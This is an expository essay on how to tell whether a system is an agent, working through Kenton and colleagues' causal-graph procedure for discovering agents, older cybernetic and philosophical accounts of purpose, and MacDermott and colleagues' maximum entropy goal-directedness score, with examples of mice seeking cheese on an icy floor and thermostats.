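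A small cart steered by a dial could replace the mouse. A wire connects the dial to the floor's controls, so that the dial points right when a cart aimed right will probably end up on the right, and left otherwise. As long as the cheese stays mostly on the right, the cart gets it 70% of the time on either floor. Its policy changes with p in the direction that brings more cheese. With a second wire to the device that places the cheese, the cart could match the mouse in all four settings.

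The other check Kenton and colleagues require is to cut the effect of the choice. The experimenter replaces the floor with a conveyor belt that carries whatever is in the middle square to the right nine times in ten, regardless of where it was aiming, and later changes this to one time in ten. The mouse has no reason to change its aim, because its aim no longer makes any difference. The dial swings from right to left anyway, because its wire still runs to the controls. The dial's response never depended on the results of pointing right or left, so an arrow that is still there after the cut does not count as terminal.

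An engineer could make the cart pass this check too by adding a third wire that holds the dial still whenever the conveyor is running. But a device that responds to every change in the consequences of its movements, and to nothing else, is arguably no longer just wired to match. Each added wire either makes the cart less like a weathervane and more like a crude decision-maker, or shifts the question of agency to the engineer who anticipated the changes.

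When nothing the mouse does matters, as on the conveyor, any aim is as good as any other, and a real mouse might switch aims out of restlessness or superstition. The experimenter would then mistake a mouse that does seek cheese for a dial. The reasoning behind the test is sound if we assume that the mouse changes its policy only when it has something to gain.

### From experiments to a decision and a goal

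So far we have known that the mouse chooses and that the cheese is probably its goal. Kenton and colleagues' two-stage procedure starts without this knowledge, using only a list of variables and the ability to intervene on them.

In the first stage, the experimenter looks for an arrow between every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, by varying the first variable while holding all but the second fixed. The experimenter then checks that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism, and uses the two cuts to test whether each arrow between mechanisms is terminal.

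The second stage assigns each variable a role. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, a utility if one runs out of its mechanism, and chance otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse on ice, one terminal edge runs from the cheese's usual place to the policy, so the aim is a decision, getting the cheese is the utility, and the position is chance. For the clockwork toy, no arrows run into the policy, so the procedure finds no agent. A mouse that hates cheese would produce the same graph as one that loves it, because both respond to the same changes. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to look at the direction in which the policy changes.

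Kenton and colleagues also give a reverse algorithm, which converts a diagram of decisions and utilities into the mechanised graph it implies. A researcher who has diagrammed a system can use this to work out which changes the system's policy should respond to, and then check whether the policy responds to them.

The procedure can take many experiments. In reply to a question about Kenton and colleagues' forum post on the paper, Kenton roughly estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered it in detail. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but for each pair the experimenter may have to try every combination of the other variables. The six variables in the mouse's graph make 30 ordered pairs. With only two values per variable, the other four variables have 16 combinations, so the procedure could take up to 480 experiments,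 each of which may need a long run of trials for the mouse to learn from. More efficient methods exist for systems that meet extra conditions, and an experimenter can also merge variables.

Holding everything else fixed sometimes shows what each part of a system responds to. In a common design for learning systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to pick the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to make its ratings match the actual rewards. If actions start to have different effects, the actor's behaviour eventually changes. But if we hold the critic's rule fixed, the actor's best policy stays the same, because the actor only follows the ratings. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different goals, though it finds a single agent that pursues reward if the modeller leaves the critic out of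 the list of variables.

Kenton and colleagues accept both answers, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds it, and it reads correctly or not. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out only the reading, the designer appears to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake.

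The same thing can happen with the mouse. Suppose an experimenter records only the mouse's aim and position, and the cheese stays mostly on the right. The aim changes with the floor and no recorded variable is downstream of position, so the procedure would identify being on the right as what the mouse wants. This is worse than a loss of detail, because the experimenter would wrongly predict that the mouse will keep heading right after the cheese has moved. Even "gets the cheese" may not be the end of the chain, since it may matter to the mouse only because it relieves hunger. A terminal edge therefore identifies what the mouse wants only among the recorded variables.

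### The theorem and its five assumptions

In the reprinted abstract of the journal version, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, say that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The correctness theorem states the assumptions. It says that if a system really consists of agents with decisions and utilities, and five conditions hold, then the two stages together recover the correct diagram, with every decision, utility and agent in its place. In plain terms, the conditions are:

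1. Every connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to a single agent, and contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets, every agent responds with the best policy available, in every situation it could face.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, according to a fixed order of preference.
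4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges running into them.
5. The experimenter can set the mechanism of any variable to any deterministic rule.

The proof uses the last of these to build an extreme version of the test. The experimenter always puts the cheese on the right and sets the floor so that the mouse never slips. The mouse aims right, because the proof assumes it always responds in the best way. When the experimenter instead always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse aims left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's usual place to the policy. If the mouse's aim no longer affects where it ends up, all policies are equally good, and the fixed order of preference keeps the mouse from switching between them when the cheese moves. The arrow then disappears, which shows that it is terminal.

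Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and describe the others as more benign. They are thinking mainly about which diagrams the theorem excludes. In an experiment with a real mouse, the second and fifth assumptions look much harder to meet.

The theorem requires the mouse to make the best response to every change, however little it gains. In the original setting, aiming the wrong way loses the mouse 0.40 of a cheese per trial, so it has a strong reason to learn. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.9, aiming left is better by only 0.08, but the mouse must still switch. Hammond and colleagues note that agents often settle for a policy they could improve by no more than some small amount, and that mechanised games can represent this. A mouse that ignores gains below 0.10 will not respond to the drop to p = 0.45 but will respond to the drop to p = 0.25. An experimenter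 can therefore allow for such a mouse by making large changes, although this gives up the theorem's guarantee. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that exact criteria for detecting decisions and utilities hold for ideal game-theoretic players.

An experimenter can easily set any mechanism in a gridworld, where p and q are two numbers in a program. Building a real icy floor that reliably reverses every move is much harder. To test a firm that sets prices, an experimenter would have to be able to make customers respond to price in any way whatever, including buying more as the price rises. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind the method, answered a similar objection in a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post. He agreed that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in their surroundings, but said that the main value is that the experiment could be run in principle,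 which grounds our thinking. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it also means that for most systems the theorem describes the result of an experiment we can't run.

A deeper limit is that the theorem assumes that some of a system's variables are decisions, and shows only that the experiments will find them. It can't show that whatever passes the test deserves to be called an agent, because the fourth assumption excludes anything that would pass without being a decision. The theorem therefore doesn't help people who disagree about the engineer's three-wire dial, and they may also disagree about which parts of a physical system count as a policy or a mechanism.

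Detecting a decision that is there requires much less. Kenton and colleagues list four weaker conditions: the variables include the goal or something on the way to it, the agent cares about that variable enough for it to shape the agent's policy, the experimenter can make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent can respond to those changes. A careful experiment on ice could meet these conditions, but the procedure may then also label some things as decisions that aren't.

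### Where it goes wrong

Kenton and colleagues report two cases in which the procedure gives the wrong answer, both of which break the first assumption.

In one example, a person makes choices according to preferences that a robot can't observe directly. The robot watches those choices and acts to help, and both agents get the same utility. The arrows are correct, but terminal edges run from the shared utility to both agents' policies, so the second stage assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would likewise treat a mouse and a helpful keeper as one agent if both wanted the mouse to find the cheese.

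Here the procedure gets the number of agents wrong, but it still detects that something is acting for the sake of the outcome. Kenton suggests in the discussion of the forum post that this may be the general pattern. He expects that how coarsely we describe a system won't affect whether we find agency in it, but will affect exactly how many agents we find, though he says he has no results on this. Miscounting agents is probably the less damaging of the two failures when the goal is to tell agency from accident.

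In the other case, an agent's decision affects its own utility only through how someone else responds to its policy. A baker who gives full weight is an example, if we suppose that flour costs almost nothing and customers pay before they weigh the loaf. On any one day, the weight of the loaf affects only the customer, and the baker's earnings depend only on whether the customer buys. But customers who know that the baker's policy is to give full weight will come to the shop, so the policy increases the baker's earnings even though the weight of any single loaf doesn't.

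The procedure fails to identify this baker as an agent. It tests whether the baker's policy responds to how sales turn into profit by varying that mechanism and holding all the others fixed, including the customers' policy. But customers whose policy is fixed will buy or not buy regardless of what the baker does, so giving full weight earns the baker nothing extra. The baker then has no reason to respond, so the procedure draws no arrow and classifies both the weight of the loaf and the baker's takings as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues describe this structure more abstractly, and note that their assumptions rule out agents who use their own policy to influence someone else's. They leave open which agents learn to do this. It is common among people, since anyone who guards a reputation does it.

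### How quickly, and how well

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, but real adaptation comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast and how effectively a system adapts, and to how many changes in its environment and in its goal.

The amount of cheese a mouse loses on the ice is a simple measure of how slowly it switches its aim. After the floor changes from p = 0.75 to p = 0.25, the mouse loses an average of 0.40 pieces of cheese on each trial with the old aim. A mouse that takes 50 trials to switch loses about 20 pieces, and one that takes 500 loses about 200.

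One common measure of effectiveness is regret, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one in the worst setting. The adapting mouse has zero regret once it has learned. The clockwork toy's regret is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A mouse that tosses a coin gets 0.50 in every setting, so its regret is 0.20, which is lower than the toy's even though it adapts no more than the toy does. Regret is therefore better used to grade systems that have already passed the adaptation test than to replace that test.

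How fast a system adapts also affects whether we see it adapt. MacDermott and colleagues, borrowing from Dennett, distinguish creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, and by learning from others. The mouse on ice learns by experience and needs a run of failures before it changes its aim. A planner that understood the floor could switch on the first trial after someone told it about the change. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, but a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur, so an experimenter who watched the species for a single winter would see a fixed rule.

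## Thermostats, fixed rules and trained policies

A household thermostat turns the heater on when the room is below 20° and off when it is above. It still works when windows are open or the room is crowded, and reacts to its surroundings far more than a clockwork toy does. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a unit that blows cold air but leaves the wiring unchanged.

| Room | Best setting with a heater | Best setting with a cooler | What the thermostat does |
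|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20° | On | Off | On |
| Above 20° | Off | On | Off |

The thermostat's response is right in both rows with the heater and wrong in both with the cooler. It will stay wrong with the cooler because its rule doesn't depend on what happened to the room the last time the unit came on.

A trained network can have the same limitation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose an engineer trains a network this way in a corridor of three squares, with the cheese always on the left. The network learns to go left every time. After training, engineers usually freeze the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input. If the cheese then moves to the right, the frozen network still goes left and never reaches it.

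Kenton and colleagues conclude that neither the thermostat nor the trained policy is an agent by itself, but that each is an agent when considered together with the process that made it. If the thermostat's designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Most trained policies would likewise change only if someone retrained them in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

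### Counting the process that made it

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient.

The network that goes left shows why. Its habit suits the location of the cheese because of training, whereas the rock fits the pipe by accident. If the engineer had put the cheese on the right, the same training would have produced a network that goes right. If the cheese had stayed on the left but the floor had reversed every move, training would have produced a network that aims right to end up on the left. The result of training therefore depends on what the moves lead to. Anyone who ignores the training has to class the network with the rock, and loses a true explanation of its behaviour that also predicts what a retrained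 network would do.

When the researchers discussed the paper on an online forum, one reader objected that people think of agents as physical things, whereas a thermostat together with its designers and the months they spent on it is more like a stretch of history. Some philosophers treat a stretch of history as an object, but most readers would find that strange. The same reader suggested replacing the word "agent", which carries too many associations, with "consequentialist". This is largely a complaint about vocabulary, because the larger system would have turned out differently if the heater had worked differently, whatever we call that system.

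Another reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that goes out to fight does so because of some representation of a wish to save its queen. One of the researchers replied that humans who had evolved under other conditions would have other reflexes. He therefore traced the reflex to a decision by evolution, and compared it to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant. He contrasted both with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but said his thoughts on proper agents were only half developed.

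The reply is consistent, but it allows a great many systems to pass the test. A plumber who wants to block a pipe will look for a stone of the right size, and would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the stone and the plumber together pass. That result is correct because of the plumber, and we learn nothing about the stone by including him.

The process that created a system can help explain why the system suits its surroundings, even if that process ended long ago. It affects what the system will do when those surroundings change only if it is still running. If a landlord replaces the heaters in a thousand thermostat-controlled flats with coolers tonight, the flats will be freezing by morning, even though the designers would have built something else if they had known. But if a program's owner retrains it every night, yesterday's mistakes can change tomorrow's policy, so describing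 the program by its weights at noon would be misleading. It is therefore reasonable to say that a system inherits agency from its makers, as long as nobody expects it to adapt as they would.

### Feedback and its older defenders

Earlier writers would have counted the thermostat as purposeful without considering its designers. In the middle of the twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers tried to say what purposeful machines and organisms have in common, using only behaviour that an outsider could observe. The best-known attempt came from the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

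Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock doesn't qualify, because its movement is orderly but not directed towards a final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, because people can use it for a purpose or fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target does qualify. It is guided by negative feedback: its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot.

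The paper that proposed the cybernetic definition of purpose doesn't discuss thermostats, but the definition fits one well. The error is the difference between 20° and the temperature of the room, and the heater's output shrinks that error. If the landlord replaces the heater with a cooler, the same wiring makes the error grow. If the room starts 1° too cold and the cooler lowers the temperature by 2° an hour, the room is 3° too cold after one hour and 5° after two. Engineers call this positive feedback. On the cybernetic definition, the thermostat loses its purpose when the landlord makes this change, even though the thermostat itself is the same. This is reasonable if purpose belongs to the whole circuit of switch, heater and room. But it makes purpose depend on how the circuit works now, whereas the result of the adaptation test also depends on what would happen if the circuit worked differently.

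The maker's role was already part of the problem in 1943. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that reaching a goal requires some signal from it at some time. Yet their examples of purposeful behaviour without continuous feedback include a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp, although the machine is insensitive to light and never receives a signal from the lamp. The signals presumably reached the person who aimed it, so the machine's purpose depends on how it came to be set, as it does for the network trained to go left.

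Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines goal-directedness without mentioning feedback. He calls a response directively correlated with its surroundings when three things are true. First, some earlier condition influences both the response and the surroundings. Second, as that condition varies over a range, the response and the surroundings vary together so that each matched pair produces the goal. Third, mismatched pairs would not produce it.

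For the thermostat, the earlier condition is the weather. Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. To stay at 20°, it needs 1 kilowatt when it is 10° outside, 2 kilowatts at 0° and 3 kilowatts at −10°. Cold weather increases the heat loss and, through the sensor, how long the heater runs, so the heat supplied matches the heat lost. Without this match, the house would miss its target. A steady 1 kilowatt would leave the rooms at 10° when it is 0° outside, and a steady 2 kilowatts would bring them to 30° when it is 10° outside. A heater with a maximum output of 3 kilowatts can match the heat loss only down to −10°. Sommerhoff allowed for degrees of directive correlation, according to how wide a range of conditions the match covers.

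Sommerhoff's definition also covers creation processes, because the earlier condition may lie a moment, a lifetime of learning or a species' history in the past. Once the network that goes left is in use, nothing that moves the cheese also changes the network's direction. During training, however, the engineer's choice of where to put the cheese determined both where the cheese would be and which way the network would go. The network is therefore directively correlated with the cheese over the longer period but not the shorter one. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion seventy years later, although Sommerhoff would credit the thermostat with a goal in everyday use and they would not.

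The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for two signs of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence means that it keeps to the goal, or returns to it, when something disturbs it. A thermostat shows both, since it reaches 20° from 12° by running the heater and from 26° by leaving it off, and it restores the temperature after someone has opened a window. A real thermostat overshoots slightly, but defenders of this account require only that a system stay near its goal or move towards it.

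### A ball in a bowl

A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if we nudge it, it comes to rest there again. It has plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone believes that it rolls in order to reach the bottom. The objection extends to much of physics. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* points out that stability results in mechanics resemble what biologists say about persistence, and that physicists can even describe classical mechanics in terms of goals, using principles that say a system follows the path that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible.

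Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the ball's behaviour is passive. They look for purpose only in active behaviour, and they call behaviour active only if the object is itself the source of the energy it puts out. The ball gets all its energy from whoever lifted or pushed it. But this definition excludes too much. They also class an object as passive if it merely controls energy outside itself, and their example is a bird in soaring flight. A vulture gliding down to a carcass would therefore have no purpose. Neither would a thermostat, because it only switches energy that comes from elsewhere, unless we count the boiler and its fuel tank as parts of it.

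Nagel's reply is better. He requires the variables that keep a system on course to be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of the other. In the bowl, the ball's distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. As long as the bowl and gravity stay the same, the ball can't be in one place and be subject to the force that belongs to another. In the house, the temperature and the state of the heater can stop matching if someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater. Any match between them is due to how the system is arranged, not to a law that rules out every other combination.

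This separates the thermostat from the ball, which is all Nagel wanted, but not from a system that would change its rule. The limitation is easier to see with a slightly cleverer machine. In an online discussion of the post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one participant describes a machine that gets out of mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. The participant says it seems at least somewhat goal-directed, although it contains no model of the maze. In any maze without loops, it finds the exit from every starting point, even if someone moves it partway through.

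Suppose the machine tries first to turn right, then to go straight, then to turn left, and turns back if all three fail. If a fault swaps its left and right turns, it will follow the wall on its left, which also gets it out of any maze without loops. The same rule still works after this drastic change in what the machine's actions do because of a left-right symmetry in mazes. An experimenter who checked only whether the machine got out would wrongly conclude that it had adapted. The same machine will circle forever if the wall it is following belongs to a block that stands apart from the rest.

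The post itself compares two players of noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations before each move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They make exactly the same moves, but many people feel that only the searcher is pursuing a goal. The adaptation test offers a concrete basis for that feeling. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, and both players receive the new rules, the searcher can work out new moves, while the table still holds the old ones. The participant who described the maze machine cautions against drawing a sharp line, because he regards goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum. He points out that programs that learned complicated games without any model of their surroundings still seem fairly goal-directed. He may be right that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but whether a particular rule changed after a particular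 alteration still has a definite answer.

### Two mice with the same arrows

So far the verdict on the thermostat has depended on the difference between reacting and changing one's rule. The thermostat responds to the temperature, which is an ordinary variable, but not to the way the heater works, which is a mechanism. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that this distinction may exist only in the modeller's labels.

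A mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right, and moves accordingly, can be drawn as a causal graph with three variables: the cheese's location, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. Arrows run from the location to the move, and from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese. A second mouse sees nothing but has learned over many trials where the cheese usually is. The cheese's usual location affects this mouse's policy, the policy determines its move, and the move and the usual location together determine whether it gets the cheese. If the second graph leaves out the policy and has an arrow directly from the usual location to the move, the two graphs have the same arrows.

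The procedure of Kenton and colleagues nevertheless treats them differently. In the second drawing, the cheese's usual place and the policy are both labelled "mechanism". The arrow between them passes the two cuts, so the procedure finds a decision and a goal. In the first drawing no variable is labelled a mechanism, so no arrow can be terminal and the procedure finds no agent. A modeller could label the cheese's place a mechanism in the first drawing and add a node for the policy, and the procedure would then find an agent in the same mouse. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, MEG, uses ordinary causal graphs without these labels and gives both drawings the same score.

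This is a fair criticism of the formalism. It also undermines the verdicts if nothing about the mice corresponds to the labels.

Repetition is one possible basis for separating mechanisms from ordinary variables. In the example of the mouse on the ice, changing a mechanism meant changing it in every trial, or episode, so that the mouse could learn from the change, while moving the cheese in a single episode changed only an ordinary variable. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the method relies on this division and said that the paper should have given more prominence to an appendix showing how the division follows naturally once a situation repeats.

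Using episodes, an experiment can distinguish the two mice. The experimenter waits until both have stopped learning, then moves the cheese for one morning only. The mouse that sees the cheese follows it that morning, but the mouse that has learned where the cheese usually is goes to the old place. For the first mouse, the cheese's place is an ordinary variable, and its rule, "go to the cheese", may well be as fixed as a thermostat's. To find out whether it is, the experimenter has to change something the mouse can't see, such as by reversing its moves for a few weeks.

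But the experimenter has to choose how long an episode is. Suppose the second mouse gets a hundred trials a day, starts a new tally each morning, and chooses the side that has had cheese more often so far that day. If each trial counts as an episode, the mouse changes its policy when the cheese's usual place changes. If the whole day counts as one episode, the mouse follows the same rule every day and merely reacts to what it has observed. Any learner whose way of learning stays the same appears to follow a fixed rule over a long enough episode.

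Speed of change is another possible way to distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables, though only a rough one, since mechanisms usually change more slowly. A reader on the forum objected that creatures capable of reflection can change their policy after a single event, and that others who know this will allow for it. For example, a shopkeeper may stop giving anyone credit after one bad debt, and customers who expect that will be careful about the first debt.

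The most convincing justification is that someone can change the rule and the value separately. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is fully clear how to measure it and how to intervene on it, and they extend this to mechanisms. A forum reader argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it shows itself only through the variable it governs, then it is a product of the modeller's imagination. A keeper can change the cheese's position by carrying it to the other end this morning, or change the rule by reprogramming the machine that puts it out every morning. If someone puts the cheese down once, for a single trial, changing its place is the same as changing the rule for its place. MacDermott and colleagues are right about such cases, where the label adds nothing. For a system that meets the same situation repeatedly, the label records whether someone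 changed the value on one occasion or changed the rule.

### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

A system's weights can stay the same while its behavior changes during use. One commentator on the work of Kenton and colleagues describes three cases. The first is the frozen network that goes left, which he agrees is not an agent. The second can see the whole grid and goes to the cheese wherever it is, although the cheese was always on the left in training. The third is a language model that controls a body in a simulated world. When someone lowers the gravity, the model observes the effects, reasons about them in text and moves differently, without any change to its weights. He would call the second and third systems agents, but suspects that the method can classify them that way only if we choose the right thing to call the policy.

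We can study the third case with a one-line rule: aim the same way as last time if that brought cheese, and the other way if it didn't. The rule never changes, and applying it requires only the last aim and its result. On the icy floor in its original setting, aiming right succeeds in 70% of trials and aiming left in 30%. The rule therefore switches direction after 30% of right aims and 70% of left aims, so in the long run it aims right 70% of the time. After the floor begins to reverse most moves, the same rule aims left 70% of the time. An experimenter who measured the policy over many trials, as Kenton and colleagues prescribe, would find that it had changed with the floor.

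The rule also passes the check that the cart with the dial failed. On a conveyor belt that ignores the mouse's aim, both aims have the same chance of bringing cheese. As long as that chance is below 100%, the rule abandons them equally often and aims right half the time. Its response disappears when the aim has no effect, as it should for a terminal edge. The rule doesn't meet the theorem's second assumption, because it gets the cheese in only 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) when 70% is possible. But it does adapt, so a system can pass the adaptation test with no planning, no model of the world and hardly any memory, and readers who find this absurd have a reason to require more than adaptation for agency.

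The table applies the same reasoning to three networks, all with frozen weights, on a floor that doesn't slip.

| Frozen network | The cheese moves in plain sight | The floor reverses every move |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Goes left | Keeps aiming left |
| Goes to the cheese it sees | Follows the cheese | Keeps aiming at the cheese and moves away from it |
| Also remembers recent results and uses them | Follows the cheese | Changes its aim after some failures |

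The first two networks have fixed rules. The second looks much more alive than the first, but it belongs with the thermostat, contrary to the commentator's view, because it responds to where the cheese is and not to what its own moves do. The third network counts as an agent if each trial is treated as an episode. If the whole session is treated as one episode, the network has a fixed rule that takes its own history as an input. For most purposes the shorter episode is the better choice, because people usually want to know whether a system will adjust while they are using it. Kenton and colleagues leave room for this when they say that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent. Their reason is that a frozen policy can't adapt to a change in how its actions influence the world, but a network with a working memory may be able to.

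Judged by the commentator's example, the language model belongs with the third network. But the example is imaginary, and frozen weights limit this kind of adaptation. A model can adjust only to changes it can detect and its training has equipped it to handle, and it loses the adjustment when the session ends unless something saves it. It may cope with weak gravity but fail when someone swaps the controls, so each kind of change needs its own test.

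### Relative to a frame

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include its designers, and whether the learning mouse counts depends on the length of an episode. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency is likewise relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior commitments about what to count.

Abel and colleagues define a system as having agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to suit that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice. Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick shows this for boundaries, since we may count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole network or only around the last few layers,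 and even which policy is best can depend on where we draw it. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues use the work of Kenton and colleagues to make this contrast precise, and observe that the result depends entirely on which causal variables the modeller has picked. For adaptation, they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

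Kenton and colleagues concede the point about variables, as their example of the thermometer and its blueprint showed. They too describe a choice of variables as a frame.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. In its last step, they reason that agency must depend on a frame because it requires all four properties together and each of them depends on a frame. This doesn't follow for every system. A stone that rolled into a pipe by chance may have a boundary on one way of drawing it and not on another, but the stone never responded to the width of the pipe, so no sensible choice of variables or episodes will reveal such a response. The stone is therefore not an agent in any frame worth considering. The argument does establish that whether something is an agent can depend on the frame for many systems, clearly including the thermostat.

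Abel and colleagues go too far when they also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame of reference too. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither figure is arbitrary. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, including when the passenger will reach the next station. Likewise, one person may say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, and another that the thermostat and its designers together are one, but both expect the flat to be freezing tomorrow and the next model to have different wiring. They would really disagree only if they predicted different results for the same experiment.

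Agency differs from speed in that physicists have an exact formula for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has one for agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that its power to predict or explain might serve as a guide. The purpose of the inquiry also narrows the choice. A landlord who is about to replace the heaters should leave the thermostat's designers out of the frame, because they won't be there when the cold air comes on. A historian who wants to know why thermostats suit heaters so well has to include them. In both cases the frame has to be chosen before the experiment. A manufacturer who sells a thermostat as adaptive can't defend that claim after the pipes have frozen by saying he meant the thermostat together with his design department, because his customers were asking about the thermostat alone.

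## A mouse that sees the cheese and a walker beside a windy cliff

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no result. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system with Dennett's intentional strategy than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their main example uses the three squares again, without the ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and this mouse can tell which. Suppose it heads for the cheese in 80% of trials. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese predicts this behaviour fairly well, but to say how well, we need to know how often a mouse that wants cheese goes the wrong way. If we assume it never does, a single wrong turn refutes the hypothesis.

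### How the score works

MacDermott and colleagues allow for mistakes by using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For a choice between two options with probabilities r and 1 − r, the entropy is

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r).

With natural logarithms, the entropy of a choice between two options is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log 2 = 0.69, when both are equally likely. For every level of expected utility that the mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. Such a policy has only the patterns it needs to reach that level, so the goal explains all of them. These policies form the maximum entropy family for the goal.

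When there is a single choice to make, every member of the family gives option a the probability

m(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × EU(b)) over every option b),

where EU is expected utility and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the policy picks the best option more and more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst. In a maze with many steps the formula is the same, except that the value of an option also takes in the later steps, on the assumption that the policy will go on choosing in the same imperfect way.

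This is the usual model of imperfect choice in reinforcement learning, where it is called the Boltzmann policy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives another argument for it, deriving it from two requirements on choices. One is that adding or removing a third option leaves the relative odds of the other two unchanged. That requirement can be strange. A mouse that likes cheese and water equally, and has one door to each, picks each door half the time. With a second door to the same cheese, the formula gives each door a probability of one third, so the mouse supposedly goes for cheese two times in three.

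The score is

MEG(π) = the maximum, over all m in the family, of E[ Σ ( log m(d) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is a decision it makes, m(d) is the probability m assigns to that decision in the circumstances, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions in an episode, and E is an average over the situations the system meets and the decisions it makes.

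For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best-predicting member of the family also heads for it 80% of the time. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has −1, this member has β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for random choice, a difference of 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the difference is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

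MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over random choice. A score of 0.69 means each trial doubles the odds in favour of the goal, so they reach about a million to one after 20 trials. At 0.19, a typical trial multiplies the odds by 1.21, and they reach roughly 47 to 1 after 20 trials.

The score provably lies between zero and the sum of log n over all the decisions. A random policy scores zero. A policy scores the maximum if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one.

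Another proof shows that the units of utility don't matter. If we give cheese 1 and no cheese 0, the best β becomes log 4 instead of log 2, but the policy and the score stay the same. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often fix β at 1, and then the units do matter. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability is −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 when they are doubled, so the mouse would look keener on cheese just because the units changed. For the 80% mouse, the same doubling makes the prediction worse, from −0.53 to −0.82.

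### A lucky rule in a varied maze

Suppose we put a clockwork toy that always goes left in the same maze, and let r be the share of trials with the cheese on the left. Every policy in the family heads for the cheese with some probability c, whichever side it is on. Such a policy gives the toy's move a probability of c when the cheese is on the left and 1 − c when it is on the right, so its average log probability is

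r log c + (1 − r) log(1 − c).

This is greatest when c = r, where it equals −H(r). The toy's score is therefore log 2 − H(r).

| Share of trials with cheese on the left | Always goes left | Always goes to the cheese it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

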